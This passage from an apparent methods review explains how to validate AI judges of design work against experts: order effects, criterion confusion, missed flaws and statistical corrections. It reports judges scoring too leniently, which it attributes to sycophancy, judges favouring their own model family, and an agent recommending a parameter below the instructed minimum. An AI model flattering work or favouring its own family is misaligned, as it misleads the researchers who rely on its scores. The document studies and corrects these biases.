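A band structure plots the energies that electrons can have in a crystal, and a band is flat where its energy hardly changes. Okabe and colleagues used 200 pairs of crystals and asked ten researchers in materials science and condensed-matter physics which crystal in a pair had the flatter band. GPT-5.4 received the same images and question. It saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a pair counted as undecided if the model's answer changed.

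The model agreed with the expert majority on 138 (80%) of the 172 pairs where the model was consistent and most experts favoured one crystal (95% interval about 74 to 85%). Two experts agreed with each other on 86.5% of all 200 pairs. The two rates differ by six or seven percentage points but aren't directly comparable, because the model's rate excludes pairs where it was inconsistent or the experts had no majority.

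First, they cover different pairs. The experts had a clear majority on at least 193 pairs, so the model must have been undecided on at least 21 of those, which were probably among the harder ones. If the model had guessed on them and been right half the time, its agreement would have been about 77%.

Second, the model's opponent is a majority of ten, while each expert's opponent is one other person. A majority is steadier and therefore easier to match. Suppose that each expert independently picks the answer the experts share with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

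p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.865 when p is about 0.93. An expert would therefore match the shared answer, which is nearly always the majority answer, about 93% of the time. Comparing the model's 80% with this figure is fairer, and it roughly doubles the gap, from 6.5 to 13 percentage points. Okabe and colleagues also point out that their comparison understates the gap.

Ties add some uncertainty. About a fifth of the experts' votes were ties, and it is unclear how the 86.5% counts them.

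The study also used a formula for flatness, which measures how much the energy of the flattest band varies near the Fermi level, the energy up to which electrons fill the bands. The formula disagreed with the expert majority on 27 of the 172 pairs, and the model agreed with the majority on 25 of those. The model evidently picked up something that experts see and the formula does not capture, such as a band that is flat for only a short stretch.

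The model disagreed with the expert majority on 34 pairs. On 32 of these, the formula either agreed with the experts or gave no answer. The formula agreed with the majority on 83% of the pairs where both had an answer, slightly more often than the model did. A simple calculation was therefore at least as good a stand-in for the experts as GPT-5.4, and it would have caught most of the model's mistakes.

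### What a picture leaves out

Kulits and colleagues give the clearest example of a judge missing a serious fault. Their agents normally work with tools that include a validator, which reports parts that overlap or fall. Without these tools, the share of GPT-6 Astra's assemblies that passed the physical checks fell from 100% to 40%. GPT-5.6 Luna produced one valid assembly in 300 attempts, and its assemblies averaged 156 pairs of overlapping parts and 83 separate pieces.

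The judge rated Luna's unbuildable assemblies 62 Elo points higher than its buildable ones, which means it would prefer the unbuildable ones about 59% of the time. For Astra, the ratings hardly differed. Nobody had asked the judge whether an assembly could be built, and four outside views don't show every overlap. A good design score therefore can't replace a physical check.

Generated CAD shows a similar gap between appearance and geometry. *Learning Hierarchical and Geometry-Aware Graph Representations for Text-to-CAD* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared writing a CAD script directly from a written request with first planning how the parts fit together. A VLM scored the resulting objects' spatial relations, and a separate check measured whether the parts met constraints on contact, alignment and orientation. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

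| Model and test set | VLM's spatial score, direct → planned | Constraint check, direct → planned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, familiar requests | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.38 → 0.66 |
| GPT-5, unfamiliar requests | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, familiar requests | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, unfamiliar requests | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.51 → 0.55 |

In the first row, the constraint score rose by more than two thirds while the VLM's spatial score fell slightly. The VLM may still be right, because an object can match a request in general even if its parts don't touch. The researchers also designed the constraint check, which rewards the kind of relationship their planning method writes down. Even so, anyone relying on the VLM's spatial score alone would have missed most of the improvement.

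Gong and colleagues also use a model to decide whether generated objects are correct before adding similar examples to the training data. Percentage agreement is not enough to evaluate pass-or-fail decisions like these. Suppose 90 of 100 CAD models are good, and a judge passes all 90 but also passes 7 of the 10 bad ones. It agrees with the experts 93% of the time even though it misses most of the bad models. Researchers should report separately how many good models the judge passes and how many bad ones it rejects.

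Some properties don't appear in a picture. One agent in *TO-Agents* halved the stiffness of the material because it expected this to make the members thinner. According to the paper, that change alone would leave the shape exactly the same but make the structure bend twice as much under the same load. A judge that saw only the two shapes would have to give them the same score.

Models can also misread what the picture does show. When Kumar and colleagues had four models list the parts in a diagram, the models sometimes attached the right description to the wrong number, mostly where the lines linking numbers to parts were crowded or overlapped. Asking the models to think step by step raised the share of parts that GPT-5.2 Chat found from 61% to 82%, mainly because it had often failed to produce a usable list without that instruction. The instruction added about 5 percentage points for Claude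 Opus 4.7 and made almost no difference for Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL. Asking a judge to explain its score before giving it may therefore help little when the judge misreads a drawing.

Small perceptual errors add up when a judgement depends on many details. If a drawing has ten dimensions and a judge reads each one correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, it reads all ten correctly only 74% of the time.

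Together, these results suggest that AI judges do better on broad visible qualities than on function, load paths and manufacturability. The sketch-rating study fits this pattern, since its judges were weakest on usefulness and technical goodness. But the evidence is thin, because the studies used different models, measures and kinds of raters, and none of the five asked people to rate how well a design would work and then compared their answers with a judge's. The cantilever result is also a counterexample, since branching is visible and the judge still did not assess it as people did.

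### When to calculate instead

A judge should not decide a question that a program can answer. Running a CAD script shows whether it works. A finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and computes how each one deforms, shows how far the structure bends under a given load. These checks can also miss problems.

| Question | Check to use | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
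| Does the CAD script run? | Run it | Whether it builds the requested part |
| Do the parts touch, align or overlap? | Geometry check on the 3D model | Constraints that nobody specified |
| Does the assembly stand up? | Physics simulation | Weak joints, if the simulation treats them as rigid |
| Is the structure stiff enough? | Finite-element analysis | Loads that nobody included |
| Can a 3D printer make it? | Minimum-thickness check and a test print | Wear and long-term use |
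| Is the numerical answer right? | Comparison with the key, within a tolerance | Mistakes in the method that cancel out |

*TO-Agents* shows how simple some of these checks can be. The filter radius prevents very thin members, and the instructions set its minimum at 1.5, but in one sequence an agent recommended 1.0 and then 0.5. The judge scored only the appearance of the result, so it was not checking for this error. One line of code could have rejected both values. To check strength, the researchers added solid supports to several of the best-scoring phone stands and printed them, which tests the finished object more directly than any score based on images.

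The physical check in *BrickBench* is a useful but incomplete simulation. It treats connected bricks as one rigid body and fails an assembly if any point moves by more than three quarters of a stud's height. It doesn't model how firmly the studs grip, so an assembly that balances in the simulation could sag or come apart when built. Kulits and colleagues call the check necessary but not sufficient.

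Passing the physical checks doesn't make a design good either. BrickGPT, an older model trained specifically to build with bricks, produced valid assemblies for all 100 prompts it attempted, but these passed only 2% of the yes-or-no questions about whether they showed what the prompt asked for. A sensible order is to run the physical checks first and have the judge rate only the designs that pass. The judge then needs to be validated on designs that passed, because including obviously broken ones will usually raise the measured agreement.

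## Finding systematic errors that averages hide

An AI judge can match the experts' average and still make the same mistake on every design of a certain type. If a judge scores one design in ten a full point too high and the rest correctly, its average score is only 0.1 points too high, which would pass most equivalence tests. Researchers can find these errors by changing something that shouldn't affect the score, such as the order of the options, or by comparing the judge's errors between groups of designs.

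### Changing the order of the options

Computer vision papers often show the outputs of several methods side by side in a figure and state which is best on some criterion, such as sharpness or shape. In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) turned 309 of these comparisons into multiple-choice questions. They shuffled the outputs, withheld the caption and the paper's claim, and asked 21 VLM judges which output was best on the named criterion. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the paper's claim.

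The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was correct on 68.6% of the questions, compared with 32.2% for guessing. Authors may exaggerate the merits of their own methods, so two people who knew the field also answered some of the questions without seeing the claims. On the 88 questions that both felt able to decide, one chose the claimed winner 62.5% of the time and the other 68.2%. The judge agreed with the authors about as often as these two readers did.

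Vu and colleagues then gave six of the judges every question again with the options rotated, so that each output appeared in each position. Accuracy changed by at most 3.7 percentage points. But Gemini chose the same output in every order on only 64.7% of the questions, and the smallest judge, Gemma-4-E4B, did so on 20.4%, compared with 13.8% expected from guessing. Accuracy stayed about the same despite these inconsistencies because some of the changed answers corrected errors and others introduced them.

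A judge can favour one position, or its choices can be unstable. Three of the six judges chose the last option 36 to 39% of the time, against an expected 30%. The three Gemma judges had no such lean on these questions but still changed their answers when the options were reordered. The right remedy depends on which problem a judge has. In a further test on a larger question set, correcting Gemma-4-E4B for its favourite positions raised its accuracy by 0.9 points, while averaging its answer probabilities over all the orders raised it by 9.7 points but required 2.8 calls per question. Taking a vote over the orders lowered the accuracy of five of the six judges, partly because ties counted as wrong.

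Researchers can test a judge that compares pairs of designs for order effects by asking every question in both orders and reporting how often the winner changes, as Okabe and colleagues did with crystals. For a judge that scores one design at a time, they can keep the same rated examples in the prompt, shuffle their order, and measure how much the scores change. The three runs of the sketch-rating study don't isolate this effect, because each run used different examples.

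### Ignoring the criterion

Vu and colleagues also replaced the named criterion with the question "Which output is better overall?" The criterion made little difference to the six judges' answers, and they kept 86 to 97% of their accuracy. Gemini's, for example, fell from 70.9% to 63.8%. All six dropped to about chance when blank tiles replaced the images, which shows that they were using the images.

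This is weaker evidence of criterion confusion than it looks, because the correct answer is always the authors' own method or a variant of it, and that method may be the best on most criteria. A judge that followed every criterion perfectly could then give the same answer when asked about overall quality. Vu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a stricter test, in which two criteria favour different outputs.

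Design researchers already have the data to test whether an AI judge distinguishes between criteria. The experts rated each milk frother on four criteria, so there should be many pairs in which both experts find design A more useful and design B more unique. The researcher asks the judge which design is more useful and, in a separate prompt, which is more unique. A judge that ignores the criterion picks the same design both times, so exactly one of its two answers is right, however well it judges overall quality. Pairs that differ by at least two points on both criteria work best, because inconsistency in the experts' ratings is less likely to have reversed their order.

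Researchers can also check scores they have already collected by correlating the judge's usefulness scores with the experts' scores for usefulness and for drawing quality. Suppose that both correlations are 0.35. The reliability ceiling is about 0.76 for usefulness and 0.61 for drawing quality, so the judge reaches 46% of the ceiling for usefulness and 57% for drawing quality. Relative to these ceilings, its usefulness scores follow drawing quality more closely than usefulness.

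The amount of detail in a drawing can have the same effect. *How LLMs See Creativity*, by William Orwig and Roger Beaty, measured the detail in 1,500 hand-drawn sketches by their edge density, the share of pixels that lie on an edge. Edge density correlated with people's creativity ratings at 0.64. Five of the six models tested did worse, ranging from 0.29 to 0.60, even though the prompt told them to rate the originality of the idea. Only Gemini 3 Flash did better, at 0.68.

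A partial correlation removes the influence of detail:

r = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √((1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between judge and experts, r₂ the correlation between judge and edge density, and r₃ the correlation between experts and edge density. If these are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.64, the partial correlation is only 0.19. The partial correlation was 0.56 for Gemini 3 Flash, which is good evidence that its ratings reflected more than the amount of detail, and 0.17 for GPT-5.4 Mini. A low value means that edge density, which takes much less computation, would achieve most of the judge's agreement with the experts. It doesn't prove that the judge's ratings reflect only detail, since elaboration may be part of what people mean by creativity.

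A judge that lacks information can appear to confuse criteria. When Vu and colleagues added the original input image to questions that had one, the accuracy of the five larger judges rose by 5 to 10 points. Similarly, a judge that rates how well a CAD model matches a drawing needs the drawing as input.

### Leniency

Model judges often score subjective qualities too high. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to please. To counter it, they split the work between two models. The first reads a response and records evidence on each criterion, for example that a chosen problem is "a minor issue". The second assigns scores using this evidence and the scoring guide, without seeing the response.

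They tested the method on 200 written responses to a six-step creative problem-solving task. Two people had scored the responses, with a reliability of 0.84.

| Method | Weighted kappa with the human scores |
|---|---|
| Evidence and scoring by separate models | 0.64 |
| The same, without carrying a summary from step to step | 0.49 |
| Direct scoring | 0.24 |
| Evidence and scoring by one model together | 0.21 |
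| Separate models, with evidence for all six steps extracted at once | 0.01 |

Writing down evidence did not help when the same model also gave the scores, so using separate models seems to matter. The main risk, shown in the last row, is that the first model produces poor evidence. The second model cannot detect this, and the result is worse than direct scoring.

Kappa can rise for reasons other than reduced leniency. To show that leniency fell, Wang and colleagues rely on charts in which direct scores cluster at the high end and the two-model scores lie closer to the human ones. They tested the method only on text. With a sketch, the first model would have to describe the drawing, and if it misread a part, the second would score the wrong design. The method also uses about three times as many tokens as direct scoring and takes nearly six times as long.

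An AI judge can be more lenient than people on one kind of design and harsher on another, and an overall average can hide both errors. In *How LLMs See Creativity*, people gave AI-generated images an average of 2.39 out of 5, while the six models' averages ranged from 2.67 to 3.63. On hand-drawn sketches, people averaged 2.95 and the models between 1.79 and 2.19. If a judge scored images one point above the human ratings and sketches one point below, its mean difference from those ratings would be zero on a set with equal numbers of each.

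Orwig and Beaty conclude that models penalise visual simplicity. That may be right, but the two sets also differed in their human raters and in the wording of the prompt. The researchers had also converted people's scores for the sketches to a five-point scale, which affects the size of the gap. A cleaner test would be to redraw the same ideas in a polished style and have the judge and the experts rate both versions.

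Researchers can check for leniency by calculating the mean difference separately for each group of designs, such as rough and polished sketches, or human-made and AI-made ones. If the bias varies between groups, each group needs its own correction. In the example above, subtracting a point from every score would correct the images but leave the sketches two points too low.

Asking the judge to reason before rating does not reliably improve its agreement with people. Orwig and Beaty turned on reasoning for three models and two sets of pictures, and the six changes in correlation with human ratings ranged from a loss of 0.075 to a gain of 0.012. The reasoning is still useful for diagnosing errors. The more a model wrote about visual quality, the more its rating tended to exceed the human one, especially for AI-generated images.

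### Words over images

Two raters can give a design the same score for different reasons, which a rating scale doesn't record. Triplet comparisons, like those that Picard and colleagues gave GPT-4V, bring some of the reasons to light. The rater only says which of two designs is more similar to a third, without defining similarity or putting a number on it. With n designs, the number of possible triplets is

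n × (n − 1) × (n − 2) / 2

Keeler, Fuge and colleagues (2024), in *A Picture or a Thousand Words*, used this method to find out whether language models group designs as people do:

1. Fifteen people answered all 360 triplets for ten milk-frother sketches, and the majority answer to each became the standard.
2. Seven graduate students described each sketch in words.
3. A language model converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
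4. The researchers counted how often the distances between embeddings contradicted the majority's answers.

MiniLM, the newer of two models, gave answers that differed from people's on 33% of the triplets. For GloVe, the older model, the figure was 36%, and guessing would give 50%. The lowest possible figure is above zero because about 6% of the majority's answers were logically incompatible with others. Even a map the researchers built from people's own answers was inconsistent with 18% of them.

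One sketch uses a bicycle to power an ordinary stirrer, while another attaches milk containers to the spokes of a bicycle wheel. People grouped the first sketch with the other stirrers and considered it fairly ordinary, but MiniLM ranked it the second most novel of the ten. Keeler and colleagues suggest that the unusual word "bicycle" outweighed the part's ordinary role. GloVe underrated the novelty of a countertop turbine, which combines common parts into an unusual whole, because its description contained few rare words.

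A uniqueness scale could easily miss this. An expert might give the spoke-mounted containers a 6 because of the mechanism, while a judge gives them the same score because of the word. A triplet would reveal the difference by asking whether the bicycle-powered stirrer is more like a hand-cranked stirrer or the spoke-mounted containers. The expert would choose the hand-cranked stirrer, and the judge would choose the containers.

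Adding the picture doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the 2025 follow-up, *Exploring Human and Language Model Alignment in Perceived Design Similarity*, text embeddings satisfied more of people's triplets than embeddings that combined text and images. The study also suggests that text alone misses some of what people notice, so the result is a reason to criticize how those models combined the two sources, not to discard the drawings.

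Both studies tested embeddings, which work differently from a judge that answers a prompt. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2025) gave language models triplets of texts and asked which of the three was the odd one out. The models' answers matched experts' judgments 9 to 30% better than embeddings and word-based measures did. The texts came from education, but the same approach suits a design judge.

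A validation doesn't need every triplet. On 200 randomly chosen ones, an agreement of 67% has a 95% interval of about 60 to 74%, which the researcher can compare with the agreement between two experts. For a judge that gives scores, there are two simpler checks:

- Rewrite the designer's notes without changing the device, for example "pedal-driven" for "bicycle-powered". The uniqueness score should stay the same.
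- Keep the notes and replace the sketch with a blank image or with another design's sketch. If the agreement with experts survives, it came from the words. The text judge in the sketch-rating study, which passed most tests of drawing quality without seeing a drawing, shows that this can happen.

An AI judge may also favour designs with longer notes. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges of written answers, most of the twelve judges favoured the longer answer more than people did. Correlating the notes' word count with the judge's error (its score minus the expert's) shows whether a design judge does the same.

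### Different standards of creativity

Some disagreements come from what the judge counts as creative. Earlier research had identified 26 standards that people use to judge creativity, from originality to brand prestige. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, asked six models how important each standard was. On average, the models rated 17 of the 26 as important. These included every standard related to novelty but only one of the five that concern a product's social and market context.

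A model's stated standards may not match how it rates, so Lyu and colleagues also tested the ratings. They took 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked 1,195 people to rate the creativity of one product each. Some read only a description of the product, while others read the same description plus a sentence about its context, such as its brand or how fashionable it was. The six models rated every version.

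| Added sentence | Change in people's ratings | Change in models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Any context | +0.18 | +0.01 |
| Fashionability | +0.33 | +0.01 |
| Name brand | +0.29 | +0.01 |
| Mass market | +0.16 | −0.03 |

For credibility and social approval, people and models did not differ detectably.

Whether this is an error depends on the purpose. Ignoring brands helps when a company screens anonymous early concepts, but it is a shortcoming when the company wants to know which product customers will find creative. The participants weren't design experts, and experts may react less to a brand name. If experts react as the participants did, the disagreement would barely show in the average over a typical test set. With a brand sentence on one product in ten, the judge would be off by 0.28 points on each branded product, but the overall mean difference would change by only 0.03 points.

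The models' correlations with trained human raters on 1,103 written ideas also varied, from 0.41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini. Models that had reported more standards agreed better with the human raters, but this pattern rests on only six models, and those models may have done better for other reasons.

A researcher can run this check on a design judge by adding one true sentence of context to a random half of the designs and comparing how far the judge's and the experts' scores move. Listing the relevant standards in the prompt is an obvious remedy, but it is untested, and Lyu and colleagues leave the manipulation of standards to future research. Until someone tests it, it is safer to have the judge rate the idea and have people assess the market.

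### Scoring a design without finding its flaw

A judge may detect that a design is flawed without identifying the flaw. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, An, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered up to three elements in each of a set of professional graphic designs, for example by moving a heading or changing a font. Several people then decided whether each alteration had harmed the design. The models had three tasks: say whether the design had a flaw, pick the flawed region from four choices, and give the coordinates of a box around it.

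GPT-5 did best of the untrained models, with 72.5% on the first task and 69.9% on the second. On the third, its boxes had an average overlap of only 0.20 with the correct ones. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so for boxes of equal size, 0.20 means a third of each box lies inside the other.

Even the 72.5% accuracy may not be good evidence of skill. An and colleagues also trained a smaller model on flawed designs only, and it was right 21% of the time. If that model nearly always answered "flawed", as one would expect from its training, only about a fifth of the designs had a flaw. A judge that always answered "no flaw" would then be right almost 80% of the time, more often than GPT-5.

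The prompt matters more for some qualities than for others. When An and colleagues removed the explanation of each quality from GPT-4o's prompt, the model's performance fell most on subjective qualities, such as whether the graphics were relevant, and little on intuitive ones, such as balance. Creativity and usefulness are closer to the subjective qualities.

Engineering researchers can plant flaws in the same way:

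1. Take 50 good designs and make a damaged copy of each, for example by removing a handle or reversing a gear so that the whisk can't turn. An expert confirms that each change matters.
2. Make a second copy with a harmless change of similar size, in case the judge lowers its score for any alteration.
3. Have the judge score all the versions in separate prompts, and ask it to name the worst fault and where it is.
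4. Count how often the damaged copy scores lower than the original. If there are no ties, a judge that can't tell them apart has less than a 5% chance of reaching 32 out of 50.

A judge that passes the fourth step but names the wrong fault may still be useful for ranking. It shouldn't give feedback to designers or to an AI agent that will revise the design.

### Preference for related models

When AI models produce the designs, the judge may favour the work of its own model family. One proposed mechanism is familiarity. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites research in which judges gave higher scores to text they found more predictable, whoever had written it, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. The main difficulty in measuring the preference is that a family's work may really be better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out. A judge from an unrelated family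 provides the comparison:

| | Model A's designs | Model B's designs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Judge from A's family | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Unrelated judge | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

In this invented example, the related judge and the experts have the same overall average, 3.8. The related judge's preference for A is 0.4 points stronger than the experts', and the unrelated judge's is 0.1 points stronger. The difference of 0.3 points is the estimated family preference. The experts' preference cancels out in the subtraction, so researchers can run this check before they have any expert ratings.

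The current evidence is mixed. *PRIMEAPE* made this kind of comparison with six control judges and found that, in most pairs of judge and related model, the judge favoured the related model. *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, adjusted for each judge's strictness and each model's quality across 7,489 decisions. It found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family. Among models that judge images and text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that every tested model favoured its own output, GPT-4o only slightly. Within the Qwen family, the judge also favoured the other model in 9 of 12 pairings of different models, though 12 fair coin tosses would give at least 9 heads about 7% of the time.

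*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, however, detected no extra preference for a judge's own model. It cites a study of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own work and nine disfavoured it. Some judges probably do prefer their own model's work, often only slightly, so researchers should measure this preference in the judge they plan to use.

Using a judge from another model family is an easy precaution. Onishi, Makino and colleagues (2026) did this in *Creative Product Design under Brand Image Constraints*, which describes a system that redesigns products such as cars and bottles. GPT-5-mini reviewed each image over 15 rounds of revision, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the final scores, so the system could not optimise directly for its final judge. This guards against one bias, but the study used no human raters, so it does not show that Gemini's scores are right.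 With a panel of judges, researchers can leave out any judge from the same company as the model under test. When *CoEval* (2026) did so, no ranking changed and no score moved by more than 0.016.

Using judges from other model families doesn't correct errors that all the judges share. On ten of the questions in *VisionQ*, none of the 21 judges chose the authors' winner, and typically 17 of them chose the same other output. Human readers sometimes agreed with the judges, so not all of these were errors. Similarly, models from all five developers rated the AI-generated images, which came from OpenAI's DALL-E 3, more generously than people did. A study that compares human designs with AI designs therefore needs expert ratings of both, whichever judge it uses.

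### Checks for a design judge

| Error | Symptom in the data | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order effects | Repeated comparisons have different winners | Rotate the options, or shuffle the rated examples | Average scores or probabilities over the orders |
| Criterion confusion | Usefulness scores track the experts' drawing-quality scores | Use pairs in which two criteria favour different designs | Define the criterion, rate one at a time and test again |
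| Reward for detail | Agreement falls sharply after adjusting for edge density | Calculate the partial correlation | Keep experts for sparse sketches |
| Leniency | Mean difference varies between groups of designs | Calculate it for each group | Correct each group separately, or split evidence from scoring |
| Words over images | Scores follow unusual words or long notes | Reword the notes, blank out the image, ask triplets | Standardise the descriptions |
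| Missing context | Experts' scores move with brand or market, the judge's don't | Add a sentence of context to half the designs | Let people weigh the context |
| Missed flaws | Damaged copies score as high as the originals | Plant flaws that an expert has confirmed | Use the judge for ranking, not for feedback |
| Own-family preference | The gap between two models' designs is larger than with other judges | Compare with an unrelated judge | Use judges from other families |
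| Shared taste for AI-made work | All judges rate AI designs higher than experts do | Compare errors on human and AI designs | Have experts rate a sample of both |

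## Using a judge that is only partly reliable

Most AI judges pass some tests and fail others, so researchers have to decide which part of the rating work to give them. Researchers have four options, and the best one can differ between criteria in the same project.

| Option | When it fits | What the experts still rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the experts | The judge orders designs poorly, or the experts barely agree with each other | Every design |
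| Let the judge sort first | The judge orders designs well, even if its scores are too high or too low | The shortlist and a sample of the rejected designs |
| Give the judge one seat on a panel | The judge passes a replacement test | Every design, with one expert fewer |
| Combine many judge ratings with a few expert ones | Only averages matter, and the judge correlates well with the experts | A random subset |

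If the experts barely agree with each other, it makes sense to define the criterion more clearly before automating the ratings.

### Correcting the judge's average

A judge can rate every design, so its average is precise, but it may be biased. The experts' average has no such bias, but it is imprecise if they rate only a few designs. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, uses the expert ratings to correct the judge's average:

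estimate = judge's average over all designs + average of (expert − judge) on the rated subset

SE = √(SD_gap² / n + SD_judge² / N)

SD_gap is the standard deviation of the expert-minus-judge differences, n is the number of designs that experts rated, and N is the number that the judge rated. (Strictly, N should leave out the n designs, but this hardly matters when n is much smaller.)

Suppose a judge rates 1,000 designs and experts rate 100 of them, drawn at random:

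1. The judge's average over all 1,000 designs is 3.60.
2. On the 100 rated designs, the experts average 3.10 and the judge 3.50, so the average gap is −0.40.
3. The corrected estimate is 3.60 − 0.40, or 3.20.
4. The gaps have a standard deviation of 0.93 and the judge's scores one of 1.0, so the standard error is √(0.93²/100 + 1.0²/1,000), or 0.098.

| | Average | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
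| Judge alone, 1,000 designs | 3.60 | 0.032 | 3.54 to 3.66 |
| Experts alone, 100 designs | 3.10 | 0.130 | 2.85 to 3.35 |
| Combined | 3.20 | 0.098 | 3.01 to 3.39 |

The experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 in this example. The combined estimate is higher than the experts' average because the judge gave the 100 sampled designs slightly lower scores than the rest, which suggests that they were a little weaker than the full set. Without the judge, experts would have to rate about 175 designs to reach the same precision.

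The judge's interval is the narrowest and almost certainly wrong. Subtracting 0.40 from every judge score and analysing the 1,000 results as if experts had given them would correct the average but leave the standard error at 0.032. That is a third of what it should be, because it ignores the uncertainty in the correction, which is estimated from 100 designs.

### When the judge adds too little

The method can also give a less precise estimate than the expert ratings alone. For creativity, the gaps between the o3 judge's scores and Expert 2's have a standard deviation of 1.36, compared with 1.25 for the expert's scores themselves. If the expert rated 100 of 1,000 designs, the combined estimate would have a standard error of 0.140, compared with 0.125 for the expert's ratings alone.

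Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge a weight, w:

estimate = experts' average on the subset + w × (judge's average over all designs − judge's average on the subset)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of scores move together, and researchers estimate it from the rated subset. For the o3 judge on creativity, the best weight would be about a third, which would lower the standard error to 0.121, barely better than using the expert alone.

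With the best weight, the gain depends only on the correlation ρ between judge and expert and on the share of designs that experts rate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses it as the number of expert ratings that would give the same precision without a judge:

effective ratings = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

For 100 expert ratings among 1,000 designs, the formula gives:

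| Correlation with the expert | Squared correlation | Effective expert ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (o3 judge, creativity, Expert 2) | 0.07 | 106 | 0.126 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 122 | 0.118 |
| 0.55 (o3 judge, phone-holder uniqueness, Expert 2) | 0.30 | 137 | 0.111 |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 156 | 0.104 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 179 | 0.097 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 369 | 0.068 |

Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. By that rule, the o3 judge is unsuitable for averaging creativity scores and marginal for phone-holder uniqueness.

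A better model may not help much, because the reliability ceiling applies here too. An ideal judge's squared correlation with an expert equals the correlation between the experts, which is 0.37 for drawing quality and 0.21 for creativity. On both criteria, even an ideal judge would fall below the 0.4 threshold unless it also learned an expert's personal taste.

At the prices Edwards and colleagues assume, 1,000 judge ratings cost about $170. With a correlation of 0.70, they replace about 79 expert ratings, which would cost $66, so paying the expert for another half hour would be cheaper. The judge saves money only if each of its ratings costs less than about 6 cents, or if experts need much longer than 15 seconds per design, as they would for a full CAD model.

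### Comparing groups of designs

Researchers often want to know whether one group of designs is better than another, for example whether a new teaching method leads to more creative sketches. High agreement between judge and experts doesn't make such a comparison safe. Arawjo demonstrates this with the averaged scores of six models on 860 student essays across four topics. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, these scores agreed with trained human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66. A test on the uncorrected model scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but a test on the human scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The models had scored one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 too low, and with hundreds of essays these small errors were enough to produce a significant result. After correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

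In Arawjo's simulations of scores on a short scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that a judge with little random error makes a small bias easy to detect, and the test can't separate that bias from a real difference.

The remedy is to have experts rate a random sample from every group and correct each group separately. A correction borrowed from another group can make things worse, as an invented example with pass-or-fail scores shows. Sensitivity is the share of good designs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad designs that it rejects. A standard correction is

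true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that are really good | 60% | 55% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Designs the judge passes | 70% | 76.5% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 73% |

Generator A is actually 5 points ahead of B, but the raw scores show B ahead by 6.5 points. The borrowed correction divides every difference by 0.5, so it doubles B's apparent lead to 13 points.

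*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a correction for judge error can remain valid for new data under an assumption about the judge that the paper calls mild and realistic. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when a judge's error rates differ between models. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.18 for one model's answers and 1.53 for the other's, where 1 means no skill. Using the same correction for both models on these questions favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model before using a shared correction.

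Design judges can have the same problem. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), a judge scored the consistency of sets of designs on a 100-point scale. It scored one system's work 9.2 points lower than human designers did, and two other systems' work 1.6 and 2.0 points higher. With the same errors, if designers had scored all three systems equally, the judge would score the first about 11 points below the other two.

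### Other limits of the corrections

The designs that the experts rate must be a random sample of the designs in question. The examples in the sketch-rating study's prompts don't qualify, because the researchers chose them from sketches on which the experts agreed. Designs used to tune the prompt don't qualify either, because the judge's errors on them are probably unusually small.

The sample also can't be tiny. *Regression for the Mean*, a 2024 paper on correcting with few labels, shows that a very small sample makes the estimated weight unstable, which can cancel the gain. Arawjo advises at least 30 expert ratings per group and reports no corrected statistics below 15.

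If each student drew several sketches, researchers should select students at random and have experts rate every sketch by those students. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to data grouped this way. The gain then depends on a correlation across groups, so the figures in the table above may not apply.

Finally, the correction moves the judge's average rating towards that of the experts who rated the sample. If one strict expert rated the whole sample, the corrected average will reflect that expert's strictness. Dividing the sample among several experts reduces this risk without requiring more ratings.

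### Why single ratings stay wrong

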